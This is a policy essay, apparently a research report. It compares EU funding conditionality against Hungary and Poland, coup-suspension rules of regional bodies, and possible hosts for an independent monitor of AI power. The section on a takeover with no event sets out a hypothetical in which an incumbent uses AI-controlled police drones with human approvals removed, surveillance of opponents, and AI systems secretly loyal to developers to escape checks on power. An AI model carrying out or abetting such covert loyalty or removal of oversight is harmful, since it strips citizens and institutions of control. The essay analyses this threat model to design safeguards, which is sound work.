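Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026 and won a large enough majority to change the constitution. On 29 May, Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. The reforms included joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and phasing out the public interest trusts (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). Like Orbán's deals, this one drew suspicion, and Magyar and von der Leyen both denied that the money depended on Hungary lifting its opposition to Ukraine's membership talks (Euronews, 2026).

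Hungary formally notified the Commission in September that it had remedied the problems behind the 2022 suspension. On 23 September the Commission proposed ending the measures, and the Council did so about three weeks later. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that this released €4.2 billion, which was what remained of the €6.3 billion after some commitments had expired. The universities regained access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe. The Council lifted the measures about five weeks after Hungary's notification, but had taken nearly eight months to impose them after the Commission's.

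In mid-October the Commission was still assessing Hungary's request for €10 billion in pandemic recovery funds, which it could pay by the end of the year, according to Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei*. About €2 billion more in regional funds remained blocked. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* lists the reasons as asylum policy, a child protection law and academic freedom. Hungary had promised to address them by the end of the year, according to the report.

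Closing the Article 7 procedure was proving harder than releasing the money. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) reported that closure needs a two-thirds majority in Parliament, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had 184 members and three groups further right had almost 200, leaving them nearly 100 votes short together. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reported that socialists, liberals and greens still thought closure premature when Parliament debated it on 24 November. A vote was due in December.

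Party ties make it hard to treat these positions as independent judgments. Magyar's party belongs to the EPP, which argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches EU values. Orbán's party belonged to the same group until 2021, and in the debate Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist, accused the EPP of having looked away for more than ten years. The groups to the EPP's right had opposed the procedure from the beginning. According to Tineke Strik, the Green member who leads Parliament's work on the case, one of the official criteria for closure concerns a child protection law that restricts material about homosexuality, and the new government had not repealed it. Because such criteria are published, outsiders can at least compare a vote with the facts.

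### Poland: no reform, no payment

The Commission opened the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, after the governing party, Law and Justice, had passed a series of laws that gave politicians more control over judges. As with Hungary, ministers held hearings but didn't vote.

More pressure came from the pandemic recovery fund, which pays countries in instalments as they reach agreed milestones. The EU approved Poland's plan in June 2022 on condition that Poland abolish a disciplinary chamber that had punished judges, change the disciplinary rules and give those judges a new hearing. Poland replaced the chamber that July, but the Commission did not consider this enough, and the main payments did not start. The EU never used the conditionality regulation against Poland.

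Under the conditionality regulation, a country keeps receiving money unless ministers vote to stop it. With milestones, the country is paid only after the Commission finds that it has done what it promised, so its government goes without the money during any delay. Milestones are therefore a stronger safeguard when officials are reluctant to act, although the Commission can still be too generous in judging whether a milestone has been met.

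Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds, and in May it closed the Article 7 procedure. Donald Tusk's new government had presented a plan to restore judicial independence and had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto its laws. Much of the disputed legislation was still in force. The Commission was therefore relying on the new government's intentions, which may have been sensible but was a looser standard than requiring the law to change first.

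### What the money changed

Financial pressure changed some laws. Hungary created the Integrity Authority, published more data on public contracts and strengthened the body that represents judges, and Poland abolished the disciplinary chamber. The governments that had caused the concern were still in office when this happened. Hungary made its main proposals only after the Commission threatened to withhold specific sums, which suggests that the threat mattered.

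The effect on practice was much weaker. One of Hungary's new laws let people ask a judge to overturn a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case, but the Council found that the law left unclear what the prosecutor had to do if the judge agreed. In a joint assessment, Amnesty International Hungary (2024) and other civil society groups concluded that the government treated the EU's conditions as a "ticking-the-box" exercise at best. These groups were among the government's critics, but the EU's own auditors identified the same risk and warned that a government could reverse its reforms once the money was flowing. The Commission disputed the description and said it checked whether measures worked in practice.

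Numerical targets can have the same weakness. Hungary promised to reduce the share of EU-funded tenders with only one bidder to below 15 per cent. Officials could do this by attracting more competition, but also by inviting a second company that had agreed to lose. A rule requiring two approvals for each surveillance order is just as easy to satisfy on paper, so a monitor should also track how often approval is refused.

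The size and timing of the penalty may also explain some of the weak effect. The European Court of Auditors (2024) considered the short-term consequences limited. Hungary kept access to 45 per cent of the money in the three programmes, and farm subsidies continued. EUobserver reported the auditors' estimate that all the rule-of-law measures together affected about €22 billion for Hungary and €134 billion for Poland, but mostly in the longer term. Later losses may matter less to a leader who fears losing the next election than to one who expects to stay in office for decades.

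The hardest question is whether withheld money affected elections. Dobrev told Parliament that Orbán's system had depended on EU funds and that he lost soon after they stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026) notes that Magyar campaigned partly on closer ties with the EU while the economy was stagnating. He promised to recover the frozen money, so the freeze gave the opposition a concrete argument. But Hungarian voters also had high inflation and corruption scandals to consider, and Orbán used the dispute to portray the EU as an oppressor, which may have won him some votes. Two elections, in Hungary and Poland, are too few to separate these effects.

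The largest changes came after new governments took office. Magyar's government had changed more than a hundred laws by November 2026. It wanted many of those reforms anyway, though the prospect of €16.4 billion probably sped them up. The evidence suggests that money can get a hostile government to amend a law and help a willing one go further, but there is little sign that it can make a hostile government accept real limits on its power.

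### Lessons for monitoring AI power, and a limit

The most transferable lesson is that a panel overseeing AI power should not give every member a veto, particularly if some members are allies of the actors it watches. The EU imposed a serious penalty on Hungary under the rule that required a qualified majority, but never came close to doing so under the rule that required unanimity. More than one body may also need the power to start a case. Only the Commission can propose sanctions under the conditionality regulation, and in October 2021 Parliament sued it for failing to use that power.

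The people who decide on a penalty should also need as little as possible from the actor they are judging. EU leaders often had to weigh Hungary's conduct in the same week that they needed its vote on Ukraine. A defence ministry that depends on one developer's models would face a similar conflict in deciding whether to suspend that developer's contract. An auditor or court that buys nothing from the developer could judge the case more freely.

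A penalty can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The regulation tries to prevent this by requiring a government to keep paying farmers, companies and other recipients even when the EU stops reimbursing it. This worked less well for the universities, whose students and researchers lost opportunities because politicians had put loyalists on the boards of the trusts. If a regulator suspended an AI contract because police had misused the system, it would similarly need to make sure that hospitals and benefit offices relying on the same supplier could keep running.

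The EU case is limited as a model mainly because the EU had money to withhold. The €16.4 billion in the May agreement equals roughly 8 per cent of Hungary's annual output, and few governments depend on an outside body for that much money. Even the EU would have less leverage over Germany, which pays far more into the budget than it receives. Other regional organisations that suspend members rely more on diplomatic and trade pressure. An independent monitor of AI power would probably have no money to withhold.

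A legislature could do the same on a smaller scale by releasing an agency's AI budget in instalments. Each instalment would be paid only after an independent auditor confirmed that the required human approvals were still in place and that the people giving them sometimes refused. As in the milestone design, delay would hurt the agency and not the public. This would do little against a developer funded by private customers, or against a president who already controlled both the legislature and the treasury.

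## Regional organisations that suspend members after coups

Four regional organisations punish coups mainly by barring the new government from their meetings. They are the African Union (AU), the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Organization of American States (OAS) and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc.

These organisations have similar suspension rules. A treaty specifies a triggering event, which in the African texts is an "unconstitutional change of government". A council of member states decides whether the event has happened, suspends the country if it has, and readmits it once constitutional order returns. Like the American law that cuts off aid after a coup, these rules work only if officials agree that the event took place.

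### What the treaties name

| Organisation | Event | Who decides | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAS, 2001 charter | "Unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" | All members, by two-thirds | Suspension |
| AU, 2000 declaration and 2007 charter | Any of five listed events | Peace and Security Council, with 15 members | Suspension, then possible economic sanctions |
| ECOWAS, 2001 protocol | Democracy "abruptly brought to an end", or massive human rights violations | Heads of state | Three steps, ending in suspension from decision-making |
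| Mercosur, 1998 protocol | A break in the democratic order | The other members, by consensus | Suspension, up to loss of trade rights |

The African list is the most detailed. The OAU's *Lome Declaration* (2000), which comes from the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, names four events:

- a military coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace one;
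- the replacement of one by armed dissidents or rebels;
- an incumbent government's refusal to hand over power after losing a free, fair and regular election.

Heads of state expressly restricted the definition to these four in the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*. The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which dates from 2007 and took effect in 2012, added a fifth: any change to the constitution or legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government".

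The Lomé Declaration gives coup leaders up to six months to restore constitutional order. After that, members should add targeted sanctions such as visa bans. Under the 2007 charter, the council "shall" suspend a country once diplomacy has failed, and the people behind the takeover may not stand in the election that restores democracy.

The charter of the OAS distinguishes an "interruption" of democracy from an "alteration" of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs democracy. Under one article, either should keep a government out of meetings, but the article on suspension covers only interruptions. For an alteration, the secretary general or any member state can ask for a "collective assessment", which may lead to diplomacy and a special session. OAS officials need the government's consent to visit and examine a worrying situation, so a president under suspicion can keep them out.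 Because governments speak for their countries at the OAS, a threatened court or parliament cannot request the assessment itself.

ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) also has principles that are broader than its sanctions clause. The principles include "zero tolerance" for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means. The sanctions clause covers only massive human rights violations and cases where democracy ends "abruptly", and even then ECOWAS "may" act but doesn't have to.

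### The Americas

Soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras on 28 June 2009 and flew him to Costa Rica. Six days later, 33 members of the Organization of American States (OAS) voted to suspend Honduras and none voted against. Zelaya never served the rest of his term, and Hondurans elected a new president that November. The OAS did not readmit the country until June 2011, after an agreement that let Zelaya return safely.

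The OAS has found it much harder to act against slower takeovers. In June 2018, 19 members backed a resolution that could have led to Venezuela's suspension, 4 opposed it and 11 abstained, but suspension itself would have needed 24 votes. Mercosur, which has fewer members, had suspended Venezuela in August 2017, after the government created a new assembly to bypass the opposition-controlled legislature. A democracy clause can therefore be used against an elected leader, but Mercosur did so only after years of decline, when there was a conspicuous event to cite.

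### Africa since 2020

The AU has had far more practice.

| Country | Takeover | AU's response | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | Suspension both times | Suspended |
| Chad | April 2021 | No suspension | Member |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Suspension | Member again since January |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Suspension | Council declined readmission in February |
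| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Suspension after the first | Suspended |
| Niger | July 2023 | Suspension | Suspended |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Suspension | Member again since April 2025 |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Suspension | Election planned for late 2027 |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Suspension | Junta has postponed elections to 2028 |

Chad is the exception, because the AU did not suspend it after the army took power in April 2021. President Idriss Déby had died of battle wounds, and the constitution called for the speaker of parliament to take over. The army instead dissolved parliament and installed Déby's son Mahamat. The AU's council asked for an 18-month transition and said that the transition's leaders should not stand for election. Defenders of the decision not to suspend Chad could point to the rebels who had just killed the president, and to the wording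 of the rules, since nobody had overthrown an elected leader. Critics noted that the chair of the AU Commission was a former Chadian foreign minister. The transition lasted three years, and Mahamat Déby won the May 2024 election.

The AU charter's ban on coup leaders standing for election has had little practical force. Guinea and Gabon, the two countries that the AU readmitted in 2025 and 2026, had each elected the general who led the coup. PressAfrik's *Fin du sommet de l’Union africaine* reported that both generals attended the AU's February 2026 summit as presidents, while the chair of the AU's commission declared "no tolerance" for unconstitutional changes of power.

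Suspended juntas may also miss their deadlines for leaving power. After the coup in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, West African leaders met the next day, suspended the country and demanded that the electoral commission publish the results of the election held three days before the coup (Ulebor, *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup*, 2025). The junta promised to leave within a year. On the first anniversary of the coup, it postponed the elections to November 2028, citing a lack of technical, material and financial means (Associated Press, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028, extending its rule by two*, 2026). ECOWAS responded by expressing "deep concern" (PressAfrik, *Guinée-Bissau*, 2026). A referendum in August had already strengthened the presidency (Africanews, *Guinea-Bissau's military government defends postponement of elections*, 2026).

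The same report says that many observers suspected the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of arranging the coup to stop an election he seemed to be losing. He denied wrongdoing. If the suspicion is right, the visible takeover drew investigators' attention to the soldiers when they should also have been looking at Embaló.

Other decisions depend on which body a government approaches. The AU says it will readmit Madagascar only after a presidential election, and allAfrica's *Transition* (2026) reports that the AU's council insisted on a 24-month limit in March. Yet Madagascar took part in the Southern African Development Community's August summit, according to allAfrica's *Sommet de la SADC* (2026). Its leader, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, has publicly said that he visits other presidents to lobby for support.

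A long suspension also puts the AU in an awkward position with the people in power. After soldiers mutinied against Niger's junta in August 2026, the AU Commission's chair condemned any attempt to seize power by force (New Vision, *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger*, 2026). The junta had taken power by force three years earlier and was still detaining the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum.

### Force in The Gambia, a failed threat in Niger

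ECOWAS has threatened military force as well as suspension. President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost an election in December 2016, conceded, then changed his mind. Mediation failed, and on 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. Troops from ECOWAS countries crossed the border that day. Jammeh's army chief had said his men would not fight them, and Jammeh left for exile two days later.

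ECOWAS made a similar threat after the 2023 coup in Niger. It gave the soldiers a week to restore President Bazoum to office, closed borders and froze state assets, and Nigeria cut off electricity. The deadline passed without an invasion. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024 while Bazoum was still in detention.

The Gambia is small and almost surrounded by Senegal, and the winner of its election was ready to take office. Niger is more than a hundred times larger, and the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on it as an attack on themselves. The threat did not restore an elected government, and it led all three countries to leave ECOWAS. They announced their departure in January 2024, and it took effect a year later.

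The Gambian success would also be harder to repeat against a ruler who controlled armed drones, because they wouldn't refuse to fight as soldiers might. Any monitor that relies on membership has the further problem that members can leave. A developer could leave a voluntary accord, as the Sahel states left ECOWAS, but a statute would still bind it in any country where it wanted to do business.

### Whether the rules work

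allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising* describes Richard Fosu and Christopher Nyinevi's study of how consistently the African Union (AU) enforced its rules between 2001 and 2022. They counted 20 coups, six cases in which incumbents manipulated constitutions to stay in power, and four in which incumbents tried to stay after losing an election. The AU strictly enforced its sanctions after 17 of the 20 coups, but they found no case in which it directly responded to constitutional manipulation.

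There are only six cases, and the result depends on which amendments the researchers counted as manipulation, but the contrast is too large to attribute to chance. The AU treated incumbents who lost elections less uniformly. It supported the effort to remove Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 election and refused to recognise Jammeh in 2016.

It is harder to tell whether suspension deters coups. Fosu and Nyinevi report 80 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001, about 1.7 a year. Their own count for the whole continent from 2001 to 2022 averages 0.9 a year. Powell, Lasley and Schiel, who studied African coups from 1950 to 2014, concluded that the continent's rules against coups had helped to reduce them. But the table above lists 11 takeovers from 2020 to 2025, about 1.8 a year, even though the AU suspended almost every country involved. Either the deterrent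 has worn off or something else, such as the end of the Cold War, explains much of the earlier decline.

Marinov and Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most of those since then had led to competitive elections within a few years. The countries most dependent on Western aid tended to hold elections first. This suggests that outside pressure can shorten military rule, but it is better evidence for the effect of financial pressure than of suspension from a regional organisation. The study also predates the recent wave of coups. Guinea's suspension lasted more than four years and Gabon's about 20 months, and both ended with the coup leader in office.

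### The incumbent's way around the rules

These definitions clearly cover soldiers who seize power but seldom cover an elected leader who removes limits on their power one at a time, as Guinea's history shows.

Alpha Condé won Guinea's presidency in 2010 and 2015, and the constitution allowed two terms. In March 2020 his government held a referendum on a new constitution, which reset his term count. The AU called off its observer mission because of doubts about the voter roll, but it imposed no sanctions, and Condé won a third term that October. Soldiers under Mamady Doumbouya overthrew him on 5 September 2021. The AU suspended Guinea five days later, according to Guinee360's *Union africaine* (2026).

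Doumbouya promised that nobody in Guinea's junta would stand for president. He then introduced his own constitution and won the election of December 2025 with 86.7 per cent of the vote. By then he had banned protests, and the authorities had jailed opponents or driven them abroad (Vanguard, *African Union says lifting sanctions against Guinea*, 2026). The AU readmitted Guinea in January 2026, praising the "successful" election. Six days later, ECOWAS lifted its remaining sanctions and congratulated Doumbouya (allAfrica, *La Cédéao lève ses dernières sanctions contre la Guinée*, 2026).

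The fifth event in the AU's charter seems to describe what Condé did. But the charter doesn't specify which amendments infringe "the principles of democratic change", and another article allows amendments that rest on national consensus, by referendum if necessary. A president who controls the referendum can claim that consensus. The fourth event has a similar gap, because an incumbent who rigs an election doesn't lose it and so never has to refuse to leave. IPSS's policy brief *The Loophole in Chapter 8 Article 23 (D) and (E)* (2023) treats both clauses as a loophole for incumbents. Heads of state would have to close it, and some of them have extended their own terms.

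The AU may also make coups more likely by ignoring leaders' manipulation of the constitution and acting only after a coup. Soldiers can use a president's abuse as their excuse to seize power. Fosu and Nyinevi point out that leaders had manipulated the constitution before the recent coups in Gabon, Guinea, Chad and Sudan.

### A takeover with no event

An incumbent with loyal AI might never do anything that these texts cover. Suppose a president issues a decree that replaces a justice ministry lawyer with software. A year later, a contract moves operational control of the police drones to the president's office. A software update then removes the requirement for a second signature before the drones arm. The next election is held on time, but the police have used a surveillance system to find and intimidate opposition organisers, and the president wins.

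There have been no rebels or mercenaries, and the president hasn't refused to accept defeat. The decree might count as a "legal instrument" under the AU's fifth event, but the contract and the update probably wouldn't. The ECOWAS clause requires something to end "abruptly", and nothing has. The OAS might call the result an alteration, but its officials could visit only with the president's permission. And if executives at the company that built the drones controlled them through a secret loyalty, the president would still be in office, so a council would have no change of government to condemn.

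A definition wide enough for these cases would have to describe what has happened to the checks on power and leave the method open. In plain words, it would cover anyone who holds public office, or who controls AI systems on which the state relies, and who:

- cancels or postpones an election without lawful cause, or changes the rules to extend their own time in office;
- disables a court, legislature, electoral body or auditor that could overrule them, or ignores its binding decisions;
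- takes command of soldiers, police or armed AI systems outside the lawful chain of command;
- has AI systems altered to obey them when an order is unlawful, or conceals whose orders the systems follow.

A change would count whether it came through a law, a contract or a software update, and several small changes within five years would count together. A temporary measure would be exempt if it had a fixed expiry date and the opposition had agreed to it.

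Extending one's own time in office is the easiest of these to judge. Under a rule that a new term limit could benefit only a leader's successors, Condé would have been in breach about 18 months before the coup. In 2015, ECOWAS leaders considered limiting every president in the region to two terms, but dropped the idea after The Gambia and Togo objected. *Presidential term limits and the African Union* proposes principles for judging constitutional changes and a more active role for the AU in enforcing them. For the Americas, the Carter Center, a US non-profit that works on democracy, recommended agreeing on what the charter's existing wording means instead of renegotiating it. That would be quicker than a new treaty, but there is a limit to how broadly "interruption" can be interpreted.

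ECOWAS has a rule that would adapt well to AI. Its protocol forbids substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before an election unless most political actors consent. A similar freeze could cover any change to who commands AI systems in the police, the army or the electoral commission. Inspectors could check compliance before the vote just by comparing two versions of the access rules.

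The main objection to a wide definition is that it would license interference. Governments disagree in good faith about how strong a court should be, and neighbouring governments could use vague wording to punish one they disliked. Mercosur gave critics an example in 2012. Paraguay's Senate removed President Fernando Lugo through an impeachment that the constitution allowed, but it gave him only two hours to present his defence. The other members suspended Paraguay a week later and, during the suspension, admitted Venezuela, whose entry Paraguay's Senate had been blocking. There were real grounds for concern about the impeachment, but the other members also benefited from suspending Paraguay.

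This objection is strong enough to rule out automatic suspension for gradual changes. It is weaker against an inquiry, particularly if judges make the finding and governments decide only on the penalty. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights came close to this in September 2022, when it ruled against the decrees that Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, had used to take over parliament's powers, and ordered a return to constitutional democracy within two years. Saied didn't comply, and the AU never suspended Tunisia.

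## Who could host an independent monitor

The choice of host, the institution that collects the data, runs the monitor and publishes the results, matters a great deal. A monitor of AI power would be weaker if the governments and companies it tracked could influence its findings. African heads of state have a similar weakness when they consider whether to condemn a leader for extending his time in office, because some of them have extended their own.

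### Six tests for a host

Six questions help to compare candidates. The examples refer to the imaginary agency that replaced a justice ministry lawyer with surveillance software.

- **Independence:** could the government or a developer choose the host's leaders, dismiss them or close it?
- **Access:** can it get unpublished records, such as the agency's order log?
- **Skill:** could its staff tell whether a software update had removed a human approval?
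- **Trust:** would the governing party and the opposition each take a finding against their own side seriously?
- **Funding:** could it keep working for several years after embarrassing whoever pays for it?
- **Speed:** could it confirm a reading within two weeks?

A monitor will struggle to have both access and independence because the actors it watches hold the most useful records. A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model can stop inviting them after a harsh report, so the testers have a reason to soften their findings. Security clearances create the same problem, because the executive usually decides who gets one. A university team that relies on published documents can criticise an agency freely, but it may never see the agency's order log.

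A legal right to the records reduces the conflict, as long as the monitored actor can't revoke it alone. But bodies with strong legal powers are usually part of the state, so politicians choose their leaders and set their budgets.

### Three hosts that failed

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The bank belongs to its member governments, so it was ranking its own shareholders. Lawyers hired by the bank describe what followed in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

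In October 2017 the index team's final report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The bank's leaders were then trying to raise capital from member governments, including China's, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking. The team had already approved the report for printing when aides to the bank's president asked how adding Hong Kong's data would change the result. It would have moved China up to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons and asked about using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but that method would have raised other countries' rankings too. Staff eventually changed three data points, which returned China to 78th. One concerned a law unique to China, so changing that score affected no other country.

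Machen and colleagues did not suggest that Chinese officials had acted improperly. Georgieva disagreed with the findings about her, according to ClickOnDetroit's *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). By then she was running the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the allegations, found the evidence inconclusive and kept her in the job. The World Bank ended the index in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

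The World Bank's Doing Business index had money, expertise and good access to data, but it wasn't independent. The bank also sold advice to some of the governments it ranked. An employee told investigators that after Saudi Arabia did badly in the 2019 edition, the bank made significant efforts to work the index into its advisory contracts there. A monitor of AI power shouldn't sell anything to the actors it rates.

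The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also failed on independence, because the president could dismiss its commissioner. The bureau sits inside the Labor Department but works without the department's direction. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth, and President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the numbers were "rigged". The law gives the commissioner a four-year term but lets the president end it early. Bipartisan support did not protect McEntarfer, whom JD Vance and Marco Rubio had both voted to confirm (Hussein and Olson, 2025, *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support*).

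The dismissal does not seem to have corrupted the figures. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation, and the bureau published large downward revisions to job growth only hours before the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor in August 2026. But the dismissal made private economists worry about the data, and the bureau was already short of money and people. In 2025 it cut the sample behind its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price series. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026.

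FEWS NET, the famine warning network, failed the funding test. The US government paid for it through its aid agency, so it stopped when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reports that it published only one report, in May, between the shutdown and its return that summer. Control was passing to the State Department at the time.

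A funder can also end part of a monitor's coverage. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the network's map showed a grey outline where Somalia's report should have been. Updates on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen had stopped, and the administration had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, president of Refugees International, suspects that officials didn't want their own system to document the damage. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume reporting in September. Whatever the reason, people are less likely to notice a gap on a map than a closed website. A monitor should fix its list of watched actors in advance and publish a reason whenever it drops one.

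### Universities and non-profits

Stanford University's AI Index publishes annual statistics on AI research, investment, performance and policy. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, uses expert surveys to rate how democratic countries are. Both have skilled staff and neither has to obey a minister, but governments can still put pressure on universities through research grants, as the Trump administration did with Harvard in 2025.

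Neither project can demand an agency's records, and both are slow. V-Dem releases its data each March for the previous year, so a decree issued in January might not affect a published score for 14 months. Universities would be better at designing indicators and comparing countries than at giving urgent warnings.

Non-profit trackers can publish within days. Epoch AI can estimate computing power from satellite images, and the Revolving Door Project already follows the US government's use of AI. But non-profits can see only what is public or leaked, and most depend on grants that last a year or two. Trust is also a problem for a group that takes sides. The Revolving Door Project openly criticises the Trump administration, so its audience may include few of the Republicans who would have to support a response.

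### Auditors who work for a legislature

On paper, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) comes closest to passing all six tests. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026) reports that only impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress for specific reasons, can end the term early, and neither has ever happened. The comptroller general can sue for most agency records, though the president can shield some intelligence work. The GAO's technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

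These protections make the choice of comptroller general very important, and in late 2026 that choice was in dispute. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* notes that the GAO has repeatedly found the budget office's spending freezes unlawful. By law, a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates after a long review, but this time there was no review. A Senate committee advanced Ueland 8 to 7 on 1 December, leaving the decision to the full Senate.

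Ueland says he would be impartial, and one Republican senator believes the White House followed the letter of the law, if perhaps not its spirit. Critics are partly worried about GAO's reputation. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes a letter from 540 former GAO employees, who warn that even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss if one party regards the leadership as partisan. The 15-year term would make a comptroller general hard to remove, even a biased one.

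The GAO has trouble with access and money too. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the budget office had refused to cooperate with the GAO's audits. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that the GAO avoided a proposed 40 per cent budget cut but lost almost 200 employees. Its acting head told Congress that the losses might delay the start of new work, a drawback for a monitor that may have only weeks to act.

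Congress once had a more specialised adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment. It produced about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995 under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1993 study that found members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Despite this trust, the office's whole budget depended on an annual vote, and two years later Congress stopped its funding as part of a drive to shrink the government.

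A bipartisan group introduced a bill to revive the congressional technology office on 29 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes a duty to answer legislators' requests for technical help within 14 days and to publish an annual count of requests by party. Those rules are good for speed and trust, but the board would have to approve major assessments and could block an awkward inquiry. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding and that the most recent request was for $6 million. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and one analyst interviewed by Transformer thinks a modern equivalent would need about $100 million.

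### Government AI institutes and competition authorities

The UK AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It has skilled staff because it can pay specialists more than the usual civil service rates. But it is part of a government department, so ministers could redirect it, and it would be badly placed to report those ministers if they used AI to escape oversight.

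Its American counterpart shows how easily an administration can change such a body. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards innovation and standards (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Congress had never formally authorised it. The 2026 spending package allowed it up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft bill released in June 2026 would make it permanent and authorise $100 million a year until 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The bill would help with funding, but the centre would remain inside the Commerce Department.

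Competition authorities can compel companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, and their economists know how to analyse them. They could help track who owns AI developers and which suppliers ministries depend on. But their mandate is competition, so they have no obvious authority to ask who can command an army's drones. Politicians can also put pressure on them. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of its competition authority with an interim chair who had previously run Amazon's UK business. Two months later Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission.

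### International bodies

An international host is harder for one government to close. But governments fund these bodies too, and the World Bank's Doing Business report shows what can happen when a large member complains.

The OECD's incident monitor is fast because it uses AI to sort news articles. The AI also writes the explanations for its labels, such as the "hazard" label on the articles about concentrated computing infrastructure. The OECD states that these entries do not represent its official views or those of its members. This disclaimer gives the staff some freedom, but it also lets any government dismiss an entry as AI output.

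The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, and it has broader international standing than the other candidates. It is supposed to summarise evidence once a year without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could assess whether an indicator was scientifically sound, but it is too slow to raise alarms and can't examine the armed systems that matter most for a coup.

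The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, is better suited to judging evidence than collecting it. Its experts already assess whether new laws weaken courts or legislatures, and they can issue urgent opinions. The Council's parliamentary assembly can request an opinion on a member country, so a government can't avoid one by not asking. The commission could assess the decree that removed the justice ministry lawyer, but it would need outside engineers to examine the software. Its opinions aren't binding, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the commission.

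The table gives rough ratings. "Access" means access to unpublished evidence.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Skill | Trust | Funding | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University projects | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Non-profit trackers | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| GAO | Fair | Good outside intelligence | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Revived technology office | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
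| Government AI institutes | Poor | Good for models | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Competition authorities | Fair | Good for companies | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| OECD monitor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| UN panel | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Venice Commission | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |

No candidate does well on both independence and access, which is the main argument for dividing the work.

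### Dividing the work

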